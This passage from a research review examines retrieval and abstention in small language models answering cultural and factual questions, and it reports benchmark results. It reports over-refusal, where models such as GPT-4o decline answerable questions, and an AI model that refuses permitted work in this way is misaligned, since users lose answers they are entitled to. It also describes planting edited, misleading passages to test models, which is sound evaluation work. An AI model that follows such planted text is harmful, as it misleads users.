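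The largest test used about 34,000 English multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, covering ten countries including Ethiopia, Indonesia, Mexico and the United States. BLEnD has only 500 question templates, so many of the questions must ask the same thing about the same country with different wrong options.

Gemini did best with search, while GPT-4o mini did best with the unfiltered knowledge base. OLMo, the only one of the three with a published size in the small range, did no better with its best version of the knowledge base than it did closed-book. The study therefore provides no evidence that search helps a small model, and little evidence that this knowledge base does.

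For Gemini, the benefit was large on questions about Ethiopia:

| Method | Right answers about Ethiopia | Share of closed-book errors removed (net) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed book | 60.3% | – |
| Best knowledge-base version | 62.9% | 7% |
| Web search | 74.2% | 35% |

One of these questions is about the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, with the options "coffee", LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. Without retrieval, Gemini picked Real Madrid, perhaps because that club appeared often in its training text. With search, it picked the right answer, "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee football club, because this fact is easy to find online.

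Some versions of the knowledge base also led to the right answer, although none of the retrieved passages mentioned the club. The selective version returned only a general text about sport in Ethiopia. The researchers suggest that this text may have steered the model away from teams from other countries. The text could help only because "coffee" was among the options, and it would be little use if the model had to produce the name itself.

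The researchers attribute the knowledge base's weak results to gaps in its coverage and to poor retrieval. About 19% of the entries in CultureAtlas and 25% of those in CultureBank concern the United States. Poor retrieval was clearest on NormAd, a set of about 2,600 questions that each describe an everyday scene in a particular country and ask whether someone's behaviour is socially acceptable there. Retrieval often returned a passage about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse, which could lead the model to a wrong answer. Letting the model reject irrelevant passages helped only a little. Gemini did best with web search on this test too.

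The researchers also turned ten of the questions into requests for stories, such as one about people of various ages eating together in Mexico, and adapted each request to all ten countries. Nine people from each country rated Gemini's stories from 0 to 4 for how culturally informed they were. The ratings did not differ significantly between the closed-book, knowledge-base and search versions (p = 0.83), and there was no sign that any method worked better for particular countries.

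This null result arose partly because Gemini, when given search, sometimes summarised what it had found instead of telling a story, and the raters marked it down. In the Mexican example, the stories written with retrieved text did name more dishes and games than the closed-book story. The researchers conclude that knowing facts about a culture differs from writing like someone who has lived in it. For a system that answers in one or two words, only the factual knowledge matters much.

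Newer models have since replaced all three in the study. If the newer ones know more about Ethiopia, the gain from search may now be smaller than the 14 points the study found.

### What search adds to a 4-billion-parameter model

The Kazakh experiments give much better evidence about small models. Besides KazCulture, Maxutov and colleagues used KazMMLU, a set of 22,889 multiple-choice questions on 37 subjects, some in Kazakh and some in Russian. Each score below is an equally weighted average of the results on KazCulture and the two languages of KazMMLU. In "reasoning mode", Qolda writes out its reasoning before it answers.

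| Set-up | Direct mode: right | Direct mode: seconds | Reasoning mode: right | Reasoning mode: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 52.75% | 0.07 | 60.37% | 10.28 |
| Search with the original question | 71.98% | 1.27 | 76.00% | 10.89 |
| Query by GPT-5-Nano | 66.01% | 2.58 | 71.14% | 11.48 |
| Query by Qolda | 68.23% | 1.43 | 73.16% | 11.51 |
| Query by Gemini 3 Flash | 74.76% | 5.03 | 79.46% | 14.38 |

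Search raised scores far more than reasoning did. Qolda scored 71.98% in just over a second when it searched and answered directly, but only 60.37% when it reasoned for ten seconds without search. On KazCulture, reasoning lowered the score slightly, from 65.7% to 62.6% with search and from 49.5% to 46.6% without it. These drops are small enough to be chance, but the results don't justify making users wait for reasoning on such questions.

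The search took about 1.1 seconds, and having Gemini write the query added about 4 more. These times come from a computer with an RTX 5090, a powerful graphics card. On an ordinary laptop, the model would also take noticeably longer to read an extra 175 words.

Serper charges $0.50 to $1.00 per thousand searches, compared with $2 to $5 for the other services the researchers considered. A system that answers 1,000 questions a day would spend $15 to $30 a month on Serper, plus Gemini's fees if Gemini writes the queries. Users also lose some privacy. Maxutov and colleagues recommend using the trained Qolda to write queries when users don't want to send them to outside companies, but Serper still receives every query.

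#### Gains and losses on culture questions

In reasoning mode, the paper reports that search gained 32.9% of KazCulture questions and lost 16.9%. The abstract can be read as saying that search corrected 32.9% of the errors, but both figures are shares of all 1,334 questions. The gain-loss formula needs the gains as a share of closed-book errors and the losses as a share of closed-book right answers:

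| Mode | Right both times | Gained | Lost | Wrong both times | Gain rate | Loss rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 537 | 339 | 123 | 335 | 339/674 = 50.3% | 123/660 = 18.6% | 73.0% |
| Reasoning | 396 | 439 | 226 | 273 | 439/712 = 61.7% | 226/622 = 36.3% | 62.9% |

In direct mode, Qolda's closed-book accuracy of 49.5% is well below the break-even point of 73.0%, so search helps. The formula gives 49.5% × 0.814 + 50.5% × 0.503, or 65.7%, which matches the reported score. A model with 80% closed-book accuracy would score lower with search if the gain and loss rates were the same.

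The counts for reasoning mode are suspicious. With search, Qolda got 63.7% of the questions right that it had answered correctly without search, and 61.7% of those it had answered incorrectly. Knowing a fact beforehand apparently made almost no difference. The other tests show the same pattern:

| Test | Mode | Right with search, if right without | Right with search, if wrong without |
|---|---|---|---|
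| KazCulture | Direct | 81.4% | 50.3% |
| KazMMLU | Direct | 88.1% | 60.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Direct | 78.8% | 18.5% |
| KazCulture | Reasoning | 63.7% | 61.7% |
| KazMMLU | Reasoning | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 62.5% | 63.0% |

Some questions are easier than others, so a model should tend to get the same ones right with and without search, as Qolda did in direct mode. The most likely explanation for the reasoning results is that the two lists of answers were in different orders, so the comparison matched the closed-book answer to one question with the search answer to another. Matching the KazCulture answers at random would produce about 446 gains and 233 losses, close to the reported 439 and 226.

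Such a mismatch would not affect the overall accuracies, which don't depend on the order of the answers, so search would still have added 16 points. But the true gains and losses would be smaller than 32.9% and 16.9%, and the direct-mode rates are safer to use.

#### Larger models and copied questions

With search, Qolda scored 76.00% in reasoning mode, well above two larger models without search, Qwen3-32B (64.72%) and Gemma 3 27B (60.24%). Without search, Qolda scored 60.37%, below Qwen and about level with Gemma. Maxutov and colleagues acknowledge that giving every model the same search results would probably shrink or remove Qolda's lead. Their comparison is still useful to someone choosing between a small model with search and a large one without, but it doesn't show that Qolda uses evidence better than the larger models do.

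Some of the gain may also come from finding the test questions and their answers online. KazCulture and KazMMLU are publicly downloadable, and searching with the original question sends Google its exact wording. If a page contains both the question and its answer, the model can copy the answer. Maxutov and colleagues report no check for such pages.

In direct mode, search raised scores by 20 points or more in both languages of KazMMLU, whose academic questions are the kind that revision websites collect, and by 16 points on KazCulture. The larger gain on KazMMLU could mean that search found copies of the questions, but it also fits the simpler explanation that textbook facts are better documented online than household customs. Rewriting a question should make an exact copy harder to find, yet Gemini's rewritten queries raised the scores further, so copying probably doesn't explain most of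 the gain.

Anyone who uses BLEnD or another public benchmark to test a system with live search should block any page that contains a test question word for word.

### Facts never found and facts misused

Search raised scores much less on MSQA, whose questions have a single recorded answer and no answer options. Chen and colleagues gave several large models results from the same web-search system. GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best closed-book model, was left out because the researchers couldn't connect it to that system.

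Chen and colleagues describe the benefits as unequal across cultural settings, but they report the gains by model, not by language, so the results can't show whether search helped more in French than in Thai, for example. It is also unclear which questions the experiment used. DeepSeek V3.2 got 39.0% right in the main closed-book test, more than double its score here, so the retrieval experiment may have used harder questions or a different scoring method.

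The same uncertainty affects a second experiment, which tested search and translation together:

| Question | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| In the original language | 21.1 | 25.9 |
| Translated into English | 25.5 | 25.8 |

Chen and colleagues don't say which model or questions produced these scores. All 21 models in the main test got at least 24.9% right, so the 21.1 can't be any of their overall scores. In the reported results, search added 4.8 points in the original language, while translating the question added 4.4 without any search. Searching after translation added only 0.3 more. Part of the model's difficulty may therefore have been with the language rather than missing facts. Similarly, GPT-4 answered questions about Ethiopia better in English than in Amharic.

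Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the small gains. Some facts appear only in local sources that search engines index poorly, so they never reach the model. In other cases, the model receives the evidence but fails to connect it to the question. Better sources would fix the first problem, and a better model or prompt would fix the second, but Chen and colleagues don't count how often each occurred.

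The Kazakh experiments offer a rough count for a small model. Maxutov and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classify the search results for 1,089 questions:

| Search results | Questions | Right in direct mode | Right in reasoning mode | Share of all direct-mode errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the answer | 411 | 87.1% | 88.1% | 11% |
| Give partial help | 212 | 51.4% | 67.9% | 22% |
| Irrelevant | 437 | 34.6% | 55.1% | 62% |
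| Misleading | 29 | 24.1% | 41.4% | 5% |

Only 11% of Qolda's errors came after search results that stated the answer, so most would have remained even if the model had used those results perfectly. The largest group of errors followed irrelevant results, so better sources would probably help more than a better prompt. Maxutov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, attributing the limit to the small amount of Kazakh text in Google's index.

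Reasoning made little difference when the search results contained the answer, but it raised accuracy by about 20 points when the results were irrelevant. Most of that advantage probably comes from MMLU-Pro, which rewards reasoning and makes up half of the original sample, while KazCulture makes up only a sixth. The 29 misleading cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and no second judge checked the classifications.

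The differences between rows also don't measure the effect of the search results alone, because Google finds well-known facts more easily and Qolda is more likely to know those already. Maxutov and colleagues don't give closed-book scores for each group, which would show how often irrelevant results made Qolda miss a question it would otherwise have got right.

MSQA could support a cleaner test because each of its questions comes with the URL of a reliable source. Researchers could check whether the search found that page or another with the same fact, then put the relevant passage directly into the prompt. Any remaining errors would come from how the model used the evidence.

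### When search replaces "unsure" with an answer

Most of these experiments reward a model for answering. KazCulture gives the model no option to decline, and MSQA's retrieval experiment prompts it to answer directly. One test in the Google and Washington University study covers cases where the model should decline instead.

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* used about 4,600 questions that describe a person with a stereotype and ask for the person's nationality. For example, one question describes someone only as "a fighter" and gives the options Albanian, Afghan, Filipino and Guyanese. The prompt lets the model answer with a question mark if it is unsure, and only that answer counts as correct.

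Gemini did best on this test without retrieval. With search, it chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often. It also did fairly well with the knowledge base, even though one of the knowledge base's four sources was a collection of stereotypes, so extra text in the prompt can't be the whole reason it did worse with search.

The researchers think web pages can make a stereotype look like a fact. A search for "fighter" and "Afghan" will find pages that connect the two, but those pages contain no information about the unknown person in the question. The Google service may also have contributed through its own instructions to the model. The researchers can't rule this out because the service handles the query, search and prompt together.

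These questions are unusual because no search could answer them. For ordinary questions about street food, turning "unsure" into an answer may be an improvement, depending on how many of the new answers are right. With a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 3, for example, more than 75% of them must be right.

The question-by-question comparison for auditing a knowledge base also works for search if the builder separately counts the results for questions the model previously declined. An increase in overall accuracy could easily hide new errors on those questions.

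## Telling a small model to decline

The easiest way to make a small model abstain is to tell it to in the prompt. This can work very well when the retrieved passages contain nothing that answers the question, but much less well when they contain part of the answer or support a wrong one.

### The instruction and the output

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, added one sentence to a prompt that already told the model to use only the text provided. The new sentence tells the model to record the decision "abstain" and leave the answer empty if "the context does not contain enough information to answer the question".

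A one-sentence instruction can greatly reduce a small model's unsupported claims. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) three-part questions about visas, university admission and software, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Without a rule about gaps, the model made unsupported claims about 90% of the parts that the material didn't cover. A sentence telling it to answer only from the material and point out any gaps cut this to 6%, but the share of covered parts for which the model withheld answers rose from 1% to 7%. The test has only 30 cases, but *AbstentionBench* (2025) likewise found that a system prompt could make the same model abstain more without greatly reducing its answers to answerable questions.

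The software must then recognise the abstention, which is difficult if the model can phrase it freely. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, told models to output "I don't know" when no passage answered the question. On English questions with only irrelevant passages, a version of Mistral 7B output exactly those words 1.6% of the time and added an explanation 88.4% of the time. A program looking for an exact match would have missed nearly all of the model's abstentions. In *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025), an automatic classifier failed to count "the provided excerpt does not contain" as an abstention.

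Searching for the phrase anywhere in the output causes the opposite mistake, because an output like "I don't know, but people there probably like hot dogs" contains both the phrase and a guess.

Such mistakes distort the scores. Suppose a system gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. If the program counts half the abstentions as errors, measured precision falls from 75% to 67%.

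A reserved token such as NO_ANSWER avoids most of this, because it never occurs in an ordinary answer and can stay the same in every language. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) similarly trains a model to put "I don't know" in a fixed box so that software can find it by exact match. If the output contains both NO_ANSWER and a guess, the program should withhold the guess and log the case.

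Setiawan used a form with four fields: a decision ("answer" or "abstain"), the answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a brief explanation. A grammar guaranteed readable output by blocking any token that would break the form. After the word "decision", for example, the model could only write "answer" or "abstain", though it could still choose the wrong one.

The order of the fields matters because a model generates text from left to right. In Setiawan's form the decision comes first, so the model makes it before writing an answer or any reasoning. The reasoning can influence the decision only if the reasoning field comes first.

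### Prompts and forms that demand an answer

A prompt can contradict itself, and the one Bogdanova and colleagues used in their web version may have done so because it included a rule to guess. If the search returns only a passage about Georgian street food, the model cannot both guess an answer about Azerbaijan and follow a rule to return NO_ANSWER when no text supports an answer.

A form with a compulsory answer field has much the same effect as a rule to guess. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed 13 models social-media posts with counts of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. The table gives the share of outputs that invented a reaction:

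| Model | Free text | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form that requires an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 nearly always declined in free text and always declined when the form gave it the option, but it invented a reaction every time the form required one. In an earlier version of the task, an explicit instruction not to infer people's feelings cut invented reactions in free text from 39% to 4%. With compulsory fields, the instruction made no difference to four of six models, including Llama 3.1, though Usman ran only ten trials per model.

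The small models invented reactions even when the form let them decline. In Setiawan's experiment, however, the same Llama 3.1 model declined almost every time the evidence was missing. Setiawan's separate decision field may explain the difference, since Usman's form offered "insufficient evidence" only as one possible value within each answer field. But the tasks also differ, and a model may be more likely to guess about a post with 12,400 likes than about a factual question. A builder should therefore test any form on the intended model with questions that the text doesn't answer.

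### Missing and misleading passages

Setiawan built a test called GRAB-RAG to find out whether small models abstain for the right reasons. It uses 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The same questions appear with different sets of five passages:

| Condition | Passages in the prompt | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
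| Supportive | Five with the answer | Answer |
| Degraded | Three with the answer, two distractors | Answer |
| Missing | Five distractors | Abstain |
| Misleading | One edited to support a wrong answer, four distractors | Abstain |

Each question has only one or two genuine answer passages, so Setiawan repeated them to fill the supportive and degraded sets.

To make a misleading passage, a program finds the answer in a genuine passage and replaces it with something of the same type. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the genuine passage names Tami Lynn, born in 1942 in New Orleans. The program changes the name to Anne Archer and leaves the rest, so the passage reads as naturally as before. It shifts years by 10, 20 or 30 and other numbers by roughly 10% to 30%. It then checks that the right answer no longer appears. For the question about Azerbaijan, the equivalent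 edit would change "doner kebab" to "khachapuri" in an article on Azerbaijani street food.

The program could make acceptable edits for 202 Natural Questions items and 330 HotpotQA items. Setiawan checked 200 of the edits and judged 59% fluent, 28% slightly awkward or with a clue left in, and 13% broken. One broken passage describes a conflict between Indonesia and Samuel Adams Brewery. Leaving out the broken passages made the models' results slightly worse.

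The models were Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), all compressed to 4 bits per parameter and run on one consumer graphics card. Setiawan tried five policies. The table gives the share of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two question sets:

| Policy | Missing | Misleading | Supportive | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
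| Instruction to abstain | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 79.0% |
| Instruction to reason, then decide | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| Compare with the closed-book answer | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 32.9% |
| Check passages against the closed-book answer | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 41.3% |

With the instruction to abstain, no model answered more than 1% of either set when the evidence was missing. Most of this abstention also occurred without the instruction, probably because the form always offered "abstain" as a decision.

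Given the same instruction and one misleading passage, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were right. The models did worst on Natural Questions, where Llama answered 74.3% and Qwen 71.3%. On HotpotQA they answered 27.9% and 19.4%, perhaps because changing one fact often breaks the connection between passages. Most questions about everyday habits ask for a single fact, so the Natural Questions results are probably the better guide to them.

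Setiawan concludes that the instruction makes the model check whether the text contains enough information, not whether the information is correct. The edited passage contains enough to answer the question, and the prompt also restricted the model to the text provided, so a model that outputs "Anne Archer" has followed the prompt.

The instruction to reason step by step lowered the rate only from 41.6% to 37.8%. However, the grammar made every model write its decision before its reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning first would help.

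With supportive passages, the instruction to abstain also removed right answers. Of the 378 answers it turned into abstentions, 205 had been wrong and 173 right. This improves the score if the wrong-answer penalty λ is above 173/205, or about 0.84. The break-even point may be higher, because Setiawan required an exact match with a reference answer, so some answers marked wrong may have been right. Only 71 of the 205 had no words in common with the reference answer.

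### Checking passages against the model's memory

The last two policies look for a conflict between the passages and what the model already knows:

1. The model answers from the passages, with the instruction to abstain. If it abstains, the system does too.
2. The model answers the same question with no passages. If it abstains or reports a confidence below 50, the system keeps the answer from the passages.
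3. Otherwise, the system looks for a conflict and abstains if it finds one.

One policy compares the words of the two answers and requires them to overlap almost completely. The other uses a natural language inference model, a separate network trained to classify whether one text supports or contradicts another. The system abstains if any passage contradicts the closed-book answer.

Both checks can fail, as the street-food question shows:

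| Closed-book answer | Answer from the passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doner kebab | Khachapuri | Abstains, avoiding an error |
| Hot dogs | Doner kebab | Abstains, losing a right answer |
| None | Khachapuri | Outputs "khachapuri" |
| Khachapuri | Khachapuri | Outputs "khachapuri" |

The check helps only in the first case, where the model already knew the right answer. That was rare in GRAB-RAG. Without passages, the models correctly answered only 12.0% of the questions used in the misleading condition. When they answered from memory, they reported an average confidence of 91.4, so the cutoff of 50 removed very few bad answers.

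Weak memory caused both kinds of failure. Without passages, Phi-4-mini declined 95% of the HotpotQA questions, so the checks usually had no closed-book answer to compare, and they lowered its rate of answering from misleading text only from 13.6% to 13.0%. In other cases, wrong closed-book answers led the system to discard correct answers based on the passages. Of the questions that the instruction alone had got right with supportive passages, comparing the two answers lost 49.8%, and using the inference model lost 31.0%.

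When Llama's memory matched the planted error, the inference model could confirm the error. Under this check, Llama still answered a few Natural Questions items from misleading text and got none of them right.

Setiawan also replaced Llama's closed-book answers with the true ones, which is possible only in an experiment. With supportive passages, the share of right answers lost on Natural Questions fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, so Llama's wrong closed-book answers had caused nearly all of the loss. With two distractors among the passages, the loss fell only from 63.9% to 58.3%, probably because the inference model misclassified some irrelevant passages as contradictions. This is a serious problem because ordinary search results nearly always include distractors.

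The checks may therefore do more harm than good when misleading text is rare. In the Kazakh search experiments, about 3 in 100 sets of results were misleading. If the other 97 were all supportive, the inference check would prevent about one answer based on misleading text and withhold about 24 other answers, many of them right. Setiawan presents both checks as ways to diagnose the problem, not as methods to deploy. The checks are particularly unsuited to questions about local culture, where builders add retrieval because the model's memory is poor.

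GRAB-RAG covers only English factual questions and artificial edits, and it includes no other passage that contradicts the planted error. Misleading text about everyday habits is often genuine but outdated, or true of only one town.

### Passages that contain part of the answer

Small models also do much worse when the text is incomplete than when it is irrelevant. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They deliberately made the examples with enough information similar to those without it. For instance, answering when the director of the film *Parasite* was born takes two passages, one that names the director and another that gives the birth year. If the second is missing, the first still looks useful but isn't enough to answer the question.

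Six of the results show how often the models made each mistake:

| Model | Parameters | Answered when evidence was insufficient | Refused when evidence was sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 81.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 55.3% | 16.0% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 7 billion | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 48.7% | 11.7% |

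These rates are far above the 1% in GRAB-RAG, where the missing condition removed every passage needed for the answer. The models and output formats differ too, so partial evidence may not explain the whole gap. But a builder shouldn't expect a model to abstain near-perfectly when the knowledge base is full of passages that almost answer the question.

Partial evidence also leads models to overstate what the text supports. Mohammadi found that once the prompt told the models to stay within the material, most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". A passage about what "many families in Baku" eat could easily become a claim about all Azerbaijanis. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged Llama 3.1's answers, it flagged an unsupported claim in 8% of the covered parts. A stronger judge flagged 19% in the same answers.

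A question with several parts needs a separate decision for each part. If a user asks what Azerbaijanis eat for breakfast and when they eat it, and the passages support a dish but don't give a time, a single NO_ANSWER would discard the well-supported answer about the dish.

### Six reasons to refuse

Text can fail to support an answer in several other ways. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, had language models edit answerable questions and their passages to create six kinds of problem. The examples here are invented:

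| Problem | Example about Azerbaijan |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "What do people eat at New Year?" could mean 1 January or Nowruz, the spring new year |
| Contradiction | Two passages give different usual times for dinner |
| Missing information | The passages describe restaurants but not street food |
| False premise | "What do Azerbaijani families eat at Thanksgiving?" |
| Wrong level of detail | The question is about the country, but the passage describes two families |
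| No factual answer | "Which Azerbaijani dish is the most beautiful?" |

The model must either answer or output the code for the right problem. Some edits are mild enough to leave the question answerable, so a model that always refuses scores badly.

This was hard even for large models. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on questions with short answers, choosing the right code 73.0% of the time. On a harder set with several documents per question, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 47.4%. On the short-answer set, GPT-4o rarely failed to refuse when it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions.

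Small models scored far lower. OLMo 2 rose from 5.1% with 1 billion parameters to 19.3% with 32 billion, while Qwen 1.5 stayed below 17% at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion. The models declined more often than these figures show, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure. They often used the code for missing information when the problem was something else. A single NO_ANSWER is therefore safer for a small model than six codes.

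The models were almost never able to identify the wrong level of detail, a common problem in local sources about culture. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help much, at least for a large model. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 tokens improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Declining in other languages

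Thakur and colleagues built the main early test of this ability outside English, NoMIRACL, which covers 18 languages. Native speakers wrote questions and judged up to ten Wikipedia passages for each. The model only had to state whether any passage contained the answer, without giving it. Mistral 7B (version 0.3) shows how much the results vary:

| Language | Claimed an answer when all passages were irrelevant | Missed an answer that was present |
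|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| Spanish | 17.2% | 28.0% |
| Indonesian | 30.8% | 43.6% |
| Telugu | 74.0% | 17.6% |
| Swahili | 14.8% | 57.6% |
| Average of 18 languages | 40.0% | 25.5% |

Mistral seems most reliable in Swahili when tested only on irrelevant passages, but it also missed more than half the Swahili answers that were present, so much of its apparent caution may come from not understanding the text. Thakur and colleagues suggest another reason, that searching a small Wikipedia tends to return obviously irrelevant passages. That could explain the low rate of false claims but not the missed answers.

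Changing the prompt mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. Repeating the instructions at the end cut missed answers from 25.5% to 10.3% but raised false claims from 40.0% to 55.9%. Asking for an explanation first lowered false claims to 30.3% but raised missed answers to 33.8%. The two rates added up to between 64 and 68 points in all four versions of the prompt. The wording therefore affected how often Mistral answered much more than how well it identified relevant text.

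Later tests found similar problems. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), a warning that some maths problems had no solution made every model abstain more. The multilingual models recognised unsolvable problems about equally well in English, French and Greek, but wrongly declined more solvable ones in French and Greek. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found needless refusals in both Japanese and English. It also found that many models relied on a single source when passages contradicted each other. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) measured unsupported content instead of refusals and found more of it in Icelandic than in English, Danish or German.

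A builder should therefore measure false claims and missed answers separately in each language. A prompt adjusted on English questions could cause the model to invent answers in Telugu and decline almost every question in Swahili.

### Replacing useless passages with a refusal

What the search step returns can matter more than the rule in the prompt. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested search agents, which are models that call a search tool and can search again after reading the results. The researchers removed the answers from a Wikipedia index and changed what the tool returned. Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) abstained at these rates:

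| What the model received | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 15.2% | 12.3% |
| The same, with a system-prompt rule to answer "unknown" without evidence | 19.5% | 17.7% |
| The same passages after a low-confidence warning | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| A message that the search found nothing reliable, and no passages | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| The same message, with advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 94.9% | 98.7% |

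The warning made little difference while the passages were still visible. Removing the passages and explaining why worked far better. By contrast, the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory after the message and abstained more often when the rule was in the system prompt.

The researchers knew when to send the message because they had deleted the answers themselves, but a real system has to detect a failed search. Their simplest detector used only the search engine's scores, with false alarms limited to about 5%. It sent the message for just 16% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 37% of those from HotpotQA, which raised Qwen3's abstention rate to 25.7% on both sets.

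## Checking the evidence and setting a threshold before the answer goes out

A builder who cannot rely on the prompt can put a check between the model and the user. The program computes a score for each draft answer, releases the answer if the score passes a threshold and otherwise outputs NO_ANSWER. The model stays unchanged, so the builder can move the threshold whenever the wrong-answer penalty λ changes. Several signals can supply the score:

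| Signal | How it works | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval scores | The program checks how well the top passages match the question | Almost none | A distractor can match as well as a useful passage |
| Sufficiency rating | A second model judges whether the passages can answer the question | One model call | False or outdated text can count as sufficient |
| Stated confidence | The model gives a number from 0 to 100 | A few tokens | Wrong answers also get high numbers |
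| Token probabilities | The program averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost none | Familiar wording can raise the score of a wrong answer |
| Repeated answers | The model answers perhaps ten times and the program measures agreement | Ten generations | The model can repeat the same mistake |
| Probe | A small classifier reads the model's internal activations | Almost none once trained | It needs an open model and many graded answers |
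| Independent sources | The program compares answers from separate texts | Another search and answer | Websites copy one another |

The retrieval-score method in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) runs in less than a millisecond without a model call. It estimates whether the search found the answer, but not whether the model will use it correctly.

### Rating whether the text is sufficient

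Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. A rater can judge this without knowing the right answer, so the check can be used on live questions. The definition excludes text that leaves several answers open. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. This rule is awkward for questions about culture, where several answers may be acceptable. A rater might reject a passage because it names both kebabs and burgers as favourite British street foods, although either answer would be acceptable.

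The researchers tested automatic raters on 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the labels 93.0% of the time. FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model built for grading, reached 87.8%. Simply checking whether the passages contained the known right answer reached 80.9%, but a live system has no such answer to look for. (The FLAMe prompt printed in the paper swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so anyone copying it should correct them.)

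The same 115 examples show how four models from 2024 behaved, in per cent:

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
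| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Gemma, the smallest of the four, made the most errors when the text was sufficient. The gap was much wider on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. With sufficient text, Gemma answered 23.3% of those questions correctly and Gemini 83.4%. A good rating is therefore little evidence that a weak model will read the text correctly.

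A poor rating of the evidence doesn't always mean that the answer is wrong. On three standard test sets, the large models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly from insufficient text, mostly because they had learned the answers in training. A system that declined all such questions would lose those correct answers. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model told to answer only from the context declined in all 147 runs with irrelevant passages, though it got 83.7% of the questions right with no context.

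Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency rating with the model's confidence in a logistic regression, which weights each signal to predict the chance of an error. They then withheld answers above a chosen level of risk. Compared with confidence alone at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), adding the rating raised Gemma's precision on HotpotQA by more than 10 points when the system answered only the safest questions. Gemini gained more than 5 points at about 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% right overall, the fitted weight for the rating was zero and adding it brought no improvement.

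The method requires a lot of computation for a laptop. For Gemma, the confidence estimate took 20 sampled answers per question plus five rounds of self-grading, and FLAMe is several times the size of a typical small model.

Two methods from 2026 replace the yes-or-no rating with a more detailed assessment. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) has the model list the information it needs, rate the support for each item and answer only if its confidence is high enough. For a question about what Azerbaijanis eat for breakfast and when, checking each item could show that the passages give a dish but no time.

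*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) uses a trained "evidence critic" to score each question. On a deliberately biased version of Natural Questions, declining to answer the lowest-scoring 20% of questions raised precision from 52.6% to 62.0%, and declining half raised it to 78.0%. Per 100 questions, declining the first 20 removed about 17 wrong answers and 3 right ones. Declining the next 30 removed another 19 wrong answers but also 11 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if λ is above about 0.55. Ordinary relevance scores barely helped, however many questions were declined, because misleading passages also looked relevant.

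### What the model's own confidence is worth

Chen and colleagues found that models were overconfident on MSQA even though the prompt told them not to overstate their knowledge. Most models were right on no more than half of the answers they gave with more than 90% stated confidence, so at λ = 1, releasing even those answers would usually lower the score.

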